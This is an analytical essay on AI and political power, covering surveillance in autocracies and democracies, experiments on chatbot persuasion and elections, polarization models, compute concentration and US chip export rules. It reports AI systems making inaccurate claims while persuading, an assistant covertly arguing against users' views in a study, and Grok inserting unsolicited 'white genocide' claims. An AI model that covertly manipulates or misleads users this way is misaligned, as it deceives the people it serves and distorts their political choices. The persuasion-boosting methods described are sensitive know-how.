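They point out that recorded dissent had kept rising, citing the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American democracy organization Freedom House. The project counted 5,343 events in 2025, 44 percent more than the 3,704 in 2024. Kevin Slaten, who co-wrote the comment, leads the project, so the comment and the count are not independent.

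The count has since fallen. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 events from April to June, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. The count for July to September was 948, still down 33 percent from a year earlier, according to *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Freedom House thinks much of the fall reflects censorship. In February 2026 the authorities ordered social media platforms to remove or hide posts that incite "negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half.

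If each protest left a single post, halving the posts would halve the count even if people protested as much as before. But many protests leave several posts, and the monitor also uses news reports and information from civil society groups, so some of the fall may reflect fewer protests, though it's impossible to tell how much from the count alone. Part of the earlier rise might likewise have come from better detection.

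*AI-tocracy* compares unrest with what it would have been without AI, so even a real rise in protest wouldn't refute its result. Suppose a country would have 4,000 protests in a year without police AI, and AI prevents 25% of them, leaving 3,000. The next year many builders stop paying wages, and there would be 6,000 protests without AI. If AI again prevents 25%, there will be 4,500. Protest has risen by half, but AI has prevented 1,500 protests, up from 1,000. Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures within the same calendar quarter, so a nationwide rise in unrest would not have affected their estimate.

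A slowing economy gave people more to protest about. In the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year, Freedom House recorded 60 percent more protests over unpaid wages than in the same period a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 percent of recorded protests and homeowners 27 percent. Many of these protests concern one employer, developer or local official, and the state may find them less threatening than a campaign against its leaders. AI could be fairly good at preventing political organization but do little about disputes over pay.

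Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China spent decades building its networks of officials and informants, so AI adds to a system that already worked. A government without such networks can now buy a facial-recognition system and connect it to its national identity database. Removing the system later is difficult, even if the government that bought it loses power. Their prediction seems plausible, although the study of exports can't yet confirm it.

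### The dictator's information problem

Rulers who punish dissent have trouble finding out what people think, because frightened people hide their opinions and officials who fear blame send reassuring reports. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, since repression protects rulers but also makes it harder for them to judge how much protection they need.

Suppose 30 percent of a population opposes the ruler, and half of them complain online. A model that reads every post will find that 15 percent of the population is critical. If the ruler then starts punishing critics and only one opponent in ten still complains, the model will find only 3 percent. The ruler may conclude that opposition has collapsed, though 30 percent of the population is still opposed. The ruler could correct the figure by estimating what share of opponents stay silent, but the model has no examples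 of silent opponents to learn from. A better model trained on the same posts won't solve this.

If the police mostly arrested members of one ethnic group, a model trained on their records will learn to look for more people like those they already suspected. In Xinjiang, where China has detained many members of the Uyghur minority, the police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, it collects images, medical records and phone data in sophisticated ways but uses rather simple rules to decide whom to detain. Some of the signs it treats as suspicious, such as changes in facial expression, are arbitrary. Such a system can terrify a population even if it doesn't identify the government's opponents.

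AI helps governments answer questions that don't depend on what people are willing to say. Cameras and phone records can show who met whom, and a central government could use satellite images or payment records to check an official's claim that a district is prospering. Governments can also use AI to locate and detain people for what they have already done, without knowing what they think. In Moscow, the authorities introduced a facial-recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests, and some past protesters reported being arrested shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

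AI probably makes it easier for a ruler to find known opponents, but harder to measure how many people would turn against the ruler if they thought it safe. Private conversations used to be one place where people spoke honestly, but they may become careful there too if they believe a machine is reading. Censorship can also leave a government less informed. Beraja and colleagues cite an argument that press reports of local unrest help China's central government learn what local officials would rather hide, and the censorship of 2026 presumably removed some of that information. In September the authorities announced another campaign, against staged stories of hardship in short videos. Human Rights in China worries that it could also discourage genuine accounts of poverty.

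A ruler with such tools might face fewer protests in ordinary years but get less warning of a serious one. There is little direct evidence for this. The Chinese data show that AI reduced unrest, but not whether it gave leaders a more accurate picture of public opinion.

### Surveillance in democracies

Democratic governments also watch people, often for good reasons, such as finding a kidnapper or preventing a mass attack. They differ from autocracies mainly in who can stop them. But many legal limits on surveillance were written when the cost of police work also limited how much surveillance governments could do.

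In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain someone's location history from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar histories gathered from phone apps, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't think the ruling applied to data it bought. This data was less useful when analysts had to search billions of records themselves. AI can combine those records with other data to describe one person's habits, friends and religion. This is part of why Anthropic insisted on its limit on domestic surveillance in its dispute with the Defense Department.

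*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The American example is Flock Safety, a private company whose cameras read license plates in more than 6,000 cities. Homeowners' associations and businesses own much of the data, and they don't receive the legal training that police do. Informal sharing between these owners and the police has allowed federal agencies to get around state laws. Flock Safety requires the police to log a reason for each search, but officers have often entered vague ones, which makes audits nearly useless.

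In Britain, thirteen police forces use vans with facial recognition to compare passersby with a list of wanted people. No law specifically governs the technology, only a patchwork of recommendations, so officers have wide discretion over when to use the vans. By contrast, Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck, a system it had built to detect welfare fraud, after tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens. The city also published the results.

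The researchers rightly concluded that a country's political system doesn't fully explain which of the six systems have features that enable authoritarian practices. But their comparison can't show that democratic institutions make little difference, because they looked only for those features and left the ones that restrain such practices to later work. SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six that officials had formally dismantled. The study of exports also found no robust decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI. Democratic institutions appear to matter a good deal if they can find out what a system does and have the power to end it.

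Flock Safety's camera network is hard to stop because no one controls all of it. A city can cancel its contract while the shopping center across the road keeps its cameras and continues to share footage. Limits on what the police may collect do little about footage that others collect and share. A more useful law would require a warrant to search for a person's movements, whether the police collected the data, bought it or got it from a neighbor. It would also let an independent body read the search logs and cut off anyone who misused the network.

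## Persuasion and control of information

Surveillance helps a government find its opponents, but influencing what people believe may leave it with fewer of them. AI could give governments, political parties and companies this influence by changing people's minds in conversation, flooding public debate with messages, choosing what information people see, or making them doubt all evidence, including true evidence.

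The different ways AI could influence public opinion would benefit different people. Persuasive conversation favors whoever can get voters to talk to their AI. Researchers can measure its effect by asking for people's opinions before and after, and most of the good evidence so far concerns this kind of persuasion. Flooding public debate with machine-written content helps anyone who wants to drown out critics or make a small group look large. To study it, researchers must find out how much of the debate comes from machines and how readers respond. Choosing what people see gives power to the companies that run platforms and AI assistants, and to governments that can give those companies orders. Outsiders can look for this by comparing what different users see. General distrust mostly helps people with something to hide, and researchers could detect it by checking whether people have begun to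 reject true information.

### Changing minds in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models, and rated the statement again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. The average conversation took nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points further toward the model's position than the control group moved. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after participants talked to one of the models, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

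The largest gains came from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. It made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. These percentages are relative gains. For example, a model told to give plenty of facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for one simply told to be persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to each person added only 0.4, despite how much people worry about it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

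Models seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time when its instructions emphasized facts and evidence, and 78 percent otherwise. In the most persuasive setups, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The false claims themselves probably didn't persuade people, since telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A campaign that asks a model for as many facts as possible to win arguments may therefore mislead voters without intending to.

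These methods don't require a frontier model. In the study, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. A company with better private training methods could still have an advantage, but persuasive AI seems unlikely to be limited to a few companies.

AI can also out-argue expert debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared in advance. The AI still moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had practiced against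 it. Political campaigns have needed volunteers or paid canvassers to talk to voters, and people who dislike a candidate can refuse to help. With AI, a candidate who has money but few supporters could hold as many conversations as a mass movement, if voters were willing to have them.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A party might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilize its supporters than to convert its opponents. However, signing a petition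 takes little effort, and the participants were paid to talk to the AI.

### From a conversation to an election

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of ads tested in earlier elections. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The shifts were about 10 points in Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Nature Asia's *Artificial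 intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would carry over to a real campaign.

The effect on an election also depends on how many voters have such a conversation and how much of the effect lasts until they vote:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × initial effect × share of the effect that remains.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, provide realistic figures. In their experiment, a conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. They then advertised on Facebook's parent company, Meta, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 had a real conversation, or about 0.9 percent. If support for a candidate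 behaved the same way, the change would be

0.0088 × 13 × (5 ÷ 13) ≈ 0.04 percentage points,

or about 2,200 votes in an electorate of five million. That could decide only a very close election.

Opposing messages would reduce the gain further. If a rival campaign had equally persuasive AI and reached half as many voters, the net gain would fall to about 1,100 votes. Partisan loyalty also makes voters harder to persuade. If the initial effect were 1.5 points, as for the chatbot supporting Trump, and a third of it remained, the same ad would gain about 220 votes even with no rival. This estimate assumes that each point on the preference scale equals a point of vote share.

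Party loyalty can also make people distrust the AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warned some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to change their minds about an economic question. Those who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, but they were only 28 percent less persuaded than people who received no warning.

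Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. The comparison is probably too favorable to chatbots, because it assumes that they work as well in real life as in experiments but that ads have only 1 percent of their experimental effect. The median expert they consulted put the figure for ads at 14 percent, which would lower the cost of persuading a voter by ad to about $7.

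The share of voters reached is by far the most important number in the example. A campaign that reached 30 percent of voters instead of 0.9 percent would gain 1.5 percentage points, or 75,000 votes. Campaigns can't get nearly that many people to talk to a chatbot, but a company whose assistant people already use could reach them without advertising.

### Hidden persuasion by an everyday assistant

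*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what such a company could achieve. The researchers built an assistant with most of the features of commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they had it argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would come to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

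The assistant had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4 percent of its conversations with the people it was supposed to persuade, and four in ten of those people never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app to create more openings. Even among people who encountered its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a long discussion. Some users also seem to have noticed the attempt to persuade them. Compared with users of the unmodified assistant, they rated theirs as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

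The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between hidden and open persuasion. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many participants had encountered the hidden arguments days or weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as effects did in the UK experiments, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, still about four times as large as the effect of the hidden arguments.

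A determined company could also do more than Velez and colleagues did. They changed only the assistant's instructions, kept its arguments subtle, and didn't train it to be persuasive. But they chose an issue on which many Americans have no firm opinion, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

People may also talk to assistants about politics much more just before they vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in one week of September were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5 percent. An assistant therefore has about ten times as many chances to influence voters on the day when its influence has the least time to fade. The small effect that Velez and colleagues found is good evidence against assistants gradually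 changing the public's views unnoticed, but weaker evidence about the last days of a campaign.

### Why a ruler might want a divided public

Unlike a campaign, a ruler who can shape opinion for years might not want as many people as possible on its side. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) mathematically models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change people's opinions. The elite doesn't know which policy it will want in the future, and moving opinion twice as far costs more than twice as much. In this model, polarization means how close the public is to an even split.

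Suppose moving support by *x* percentage points costs *x*². The elite's current policy has 80 percent support, but there is a 0.5 probability that the elite will want the opposite policy next year. In that case, it would have to bring support for the current policy down to 50 percent. If it waits, its expected cost is 0.5 × 30² = 450. If it reduces support by 10 points now, it pays 10² = 100 now and an expected 0.5 × 20² = 200 next year, for a total of 300. So if getting its way is valuable enough, the elite will make its own policy less popular, because a divided public is cheaper to move. In Kunievsky's model, a single elite moves the public toward an even split faster when persuasion is cheaper.

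The rulers' calculation changes if a rival might take power next, because the rival could also sway a divided public cheaply. Suppose reversing the policy is worth 400 to the rival. If support is at 60 percent, reversing it costs 10² = 100, so the rival will do it. At 70 percent, it costs 20² = 400, and the rival has nothing to gain. The current rulers may therefore want to build a majority of 70 percent, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". If persuasion became four times cheaper, they would need 90 percent, and so would have a reason to seek even more agreement. But if it became nine times cheaper, they would need 110 percent, which is impossible. In Kunievsky's simulations of long-term competition, very cheap persuasion likewise leads back to an evenly divided public, so competition between elites protects against deliberate polarization only while persuasion remains fairly expensive.

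Elites in the model have a reason to divide the public, but this isn't evidence that any real elites have done so. The model also assumes that opinions don't change back after the elite shifts them. In the experiments, more than half of the effect disappeared within about a month, which would make shaping opinion years in advance much less worthwhile. And only the elite in power can persuade anyone in the model, whereas in a real democracy the opposition, journalists and ordinary people argue back.

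### Flooding and distrust

Flooding doesn't depend on getting people to talk to a chatbot, since they see the messages anyway. AI already writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note, and covert influence operations reportedly use it too. Chen and colleagues think flooding could be cheaper than conversation, but they didn't test this. Each message would probably have less effect than a conversation. In the UK experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, even though participants were paid to read the message.

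A flood of messages can also shift power without persuading anyone. Suppose a legislator receives 300 letters from constituents who oppose a bill, and a company sends 30,000 machine-written letters supporting it. The legislator may conclude that the bill is popular, or may realize what happened and stop reading letters. Either way, the 300 constituents lose most of their influence.

Fakes can also make genuine evidence less convincing. Suppose voters think there is a 20 percent chance that a minister takes bribes, a 30 percent chance that a genuine video would come out if the minister did, and a 1 percent chance that someone would fake one whether or not the minister did. If a video appears, voters should be about 88 percent confident that the minister is corrupt. But if they think the chance of a fake is 20 percent, the same video should make them only about 35 percent confident. The minister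 benefits from other people's fakes, and from the belief that fakes are common, without faking anything. Voters can protect themselves by asking who recorded the video and whether a newspaper or court has checked it. That gives more power to the institutions that do the checking, and gives a corrupt government more reason to discredit them.

The experiment on perceived bias is a small example of how this might work. ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and warnings about bias made its corrections less effective. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34 percent completely reversed their view when they received no warning, compared with 22 percent after the strongest warning. The standard of correctness was the consensus among mainstream economists, which some people would dispute. Still, a politician who wants voters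 to keep a false belief might only have to persuade them that the AI is biased against their side.

### AI as a source of political knowledge

The abilities that make AI persuasive can also help people find out what is true. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which using AI to investigate political questions improved people's political knowledge and their ability to distinguish true from false information. The gains were about the same as those from an ordinary internet search. This is evidence against the idea that relying on AI for political information generally leaves people misinformed.

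Page also suggests that citizens could use AI to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their past statements. Politicians who expected an immediate check might make fewer dubious claims. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched Operação Serenata de Amor, a project whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. Such tools could make it cheaper to monitor officials, as AI has already done for monitoring citizens. However, they need access to records that the government may refuse to publish, and a court, newspaper or electorate still has to act on the findings.

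Assistants also make mistakes that matter to voters. Before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. An assistant might repeat the same error about a polling place to everyone who asks, misleading many more voters than a person who gives bad advice to a few neighbors.

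### Who controls the assistant?

Page's hopeful scenario requires that AI serve each user's interests and that companies have little central influence over what it tells people. These conditions may not hold. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims were out of place. An assistant that merely preferred some sources, or left out one side's best argument, would be much harder to notice.

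The company that runs an assistant controls its training, its standing instructions and often the sources it searches. A government can pressure the company, especially if it is a major customer. President Trump, who has often called AI "woke", has issued an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Campaigns and others outside the company can try to influence an assistant through the websites it reads.

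Assistants probably have the most influence over voters who have little other information. During the midterms, Anthropic found that people mostly asked Claude for information, but were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also reported that some voters were using AI to research their ballots and choose candidates. A biased assistant might have little effect on a presidential election but a considerable effect on the election of judges, who can be among the few officials able to stop a government from abusing its power.

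In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky asks how anyone could detect that a model's designers had given it an antidemocratic ideology. Companies already test their own assistants. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), for example, describes how the company measures political bias in Claude. But the public could hardly rely on a company's own tests if that company wanted to influence an election.

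Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly ask assistants the same questions and look for changes in the answers. This would probably have detected the changes in Grok's answers quickly. It would work less well if an assistant gave biased answers only to certain users, such as undecided voters in one district, because auditors' test accounts might never receive them. Auditors would also need to see the assistant's instructions and a sample of real conversations, with users' consent and their names removed. Without these safeguards, the audits could expose users' private conversations.

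## How AI capability is divided among companies, countries and the public

A biased assistant does less damage if its users can easily switch to a better one. How easily they can switch depends on how many companies can build frontier models, which depends largely on who can get the chips.

People who say that AI is concentrated may mean that few organizations can build frontier models, that few people can use them, or that few people keep the gains. AI can be much more concentrated in one of these senses than in another. OpenAI alone serves around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but only a handful of companies can build models as good as OpenAI's. A company with few competitors can set terms for its customers even if it has a billion of them. If many companies could build such models but only rich people could afford to use them,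 those users would have the advantage instead.

The gains are the hardest to trace. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so part of what customers pay them goes to cloud companies and chipmakers. When someone gets a free explanation of a lease, the benefit appears in nobody's accounts. Revenue at least indicates who has money to spend on lobbying or more chips. As of October 2026, China's six leading AI firms earned about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

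### Chips, data centers and models

Frontier models need a great deal of computing power, or compute. Epoch AI explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for the leading AI chips and attaches them to their memory. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site.

Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves 18 percent for all other countries combined, as Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) points out. 何 reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are slower models.

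Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of this compute worldwide at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022.

Companies can use AI chips they don't own. In December 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are Epoch AI's middle estimates, and the ranges for the top two overlap. Most AI compute probably went to other users, though Epoch AI expects the top developers may capture a much larger share within a few years.

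China's position looks weak by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI was using. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Why so few companies build frontier models

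High fixed costs are the most familiar reason AI development favors large companies. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and $5 a year to serve each user. A developer with a billion users spends $7 per user in the first year, while one with 20 million spends $105. The smaller developer has to charge much more or find investors who will accept losses.

The computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. The seven models with the highest estimated training computation all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and the highest is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. This ranking may leave out some large models, because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

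AI that helps with research gives a further advantage to developers with more compute, because they can run more AI researchers and more experiments. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading US developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, because running twice as many experiments at once doesn't produce discoveries twice as fast.

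Governments influence who gets chips, and this matters more when chips are scarce. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, but demand has outrun it. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) identifies chip production as the binding limit on new capacity and notes that factories take years to build. A government that controls chip exports can therefore strongly influence who competes.

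### Cheaper training and open-weight models

Better algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, reports that the compute needed falls to about a third of its previous level each year. If chip prices stayed the same, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $37 million three years later.

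But the frontier moves in the meantime. If the leaders use 4.3 times as much compute each year and use it three times as efficiently, their effective compute grows about 13-fold. Suppose a follower has equally good methods but the leader has 3.5 times as much compute. The follower's delay is then

ln(3.5) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 0.49 years,

or about six months. A large advantage in compute can therefore amount to a fairly short lead in time. This is only a rough calculation, but most measurements of China's delay are not far from it.

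The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute compared only hacking abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In November, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the overall American lead was six to nine months.

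Some observers were premature in thinking that America's AI lead had disappeared in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general test of text and cost 40 percent less. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking. A model can match its rivals at common commercial work and still be well behind at harder tasks.

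Kimi's success may also have depended on American models. The Decoder reports that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's work. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Companies that rely on it could fall further behind if the leading companies keep their best models to themselves.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. These models are a counterweight to companies that only rent out their models. A government that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it even if Moonshot raises its prices or Beijing and Washington both object. But it still needs chips to run the model, and it has no assurance that Moonshot will release the next one. If the rest of the world relied on open-weight models to limit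 the power of a few American companies, it would depend on a few Chinese companies to keep releasing them.

### Could one country's lead become permanent?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that countries at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. A country that became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could be a de facto world government. The argument has four premises:

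1. One country gains a substantial lead in AI.
2. The lead lasts long enough to matter.
3. The country can convert it into industry and weapons.
4. Rivals can neither copy the technology nor deter the country from using it.

The American lead is much larger in compute than in models. Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much compute as China, and Parrack estimates nine times. If the two countries' AI workers are equally good, nine times the compute means nine times as many workers. The ratio could be even higher because some compute goes to research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and spends half of it on research, while the United States has 9 units and one of its developers matches China's research effort with 0.5 units. That leaves 8.5 units for other uses in the United States and 0.5 in China, a ratio of 17 to 1.

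However, the American total is divided among competing companies. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in one national project. Based on figures for late 2025, such a project would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI, though combining China's chips would be difficult because they are slower, scattered and partly smuggled.

The second premise depends on the kind of growth that AI produces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple model in which an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t^n), and the leader is further along the same curve by some fixed time. If *n* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between the two economies never changes. If *n* is 2, growth itself accelerates. With a lead of one unit of time, the ratio is

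e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. The follower keeps growing faster and faster but falls further behind in relative terms.

This result holds only if the follower stays the same amount of time behind. If it halved its delay by time 2, the ratio would be about 16 instead of 150. The only delay AISI has tracked is in hacking, and it has become shorter. There is also no accelerating economy yet in which to test the model.

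The third premise involves factories, energy and raw materials. A leader might buy up critical minerals and sites for power plants before others recognized their value, or build large solar farms at sea or in space. Technological advantages have sometimes produced lasting gains in the past. Russia increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and it still benefits from that land.

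But the country with the best models may not build the most factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian countries could expand their industry faster if they reinvested more of their output or ignored environmental rules. China also has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). It could use them to slow an American expansion, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

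Parrack warns that China could also gain much of the American advantage overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying algorithms, and that US developers are not on track to keep out a determined state. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, so the lead in compute is harder to copy than the lead in models. This helps explain why the US government puts so much effort into controlling chips.

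### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2026, the government began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. In May, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued guidance that exporters still needed licenses to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. But a Chinese company could instead rent time on American chips that someone else owned in a third country.

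A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts such rentals, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked data centers, and operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

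BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around the government's existing restrictions. The rule probably makes a Chinese breakthrough using rented chips less likely. China's domestic production won't soon make up for the lost access, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling is a larger loophole. According to data in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. By comparison, OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

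The rule also gives the US government more power over countries that are not its rivals. It adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason is that buyers might divert the chips. Qualifying American companies are exempt, so a Brazilian cloud company may need US permission for a data center in Brazil that an American competitor could build without it. This could make Brazil more dependent on American companies, even if the rule has no effect on China.

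### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one country pursued dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, at first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centers. Each power would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

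A rival's threat to attack the leader's AI project is credible only if the attack would prevent more loss, on average, than retaliation would cause. Suppose, hypothetically, that the rival would lose 100 units if the leader came to dominate and 20 from retaliation if it attacked, and that an attack would stop the project half the time. If the rival thinks the project has probability *q* of producing dominance, attacking prevents an average loss of 0.5 × *q* × 100 = 50*q*, so the rival will attack once *q* exceeds 0.4. The leader then has a reason to stop short of that point or to offer reassurance. But if the leader spreads its work over so many sites that an attack succeeds only one time in ten, attacking prevents an average loss of at most 10, which is less than the 20 lost to retaliation, so the threat is not credible.

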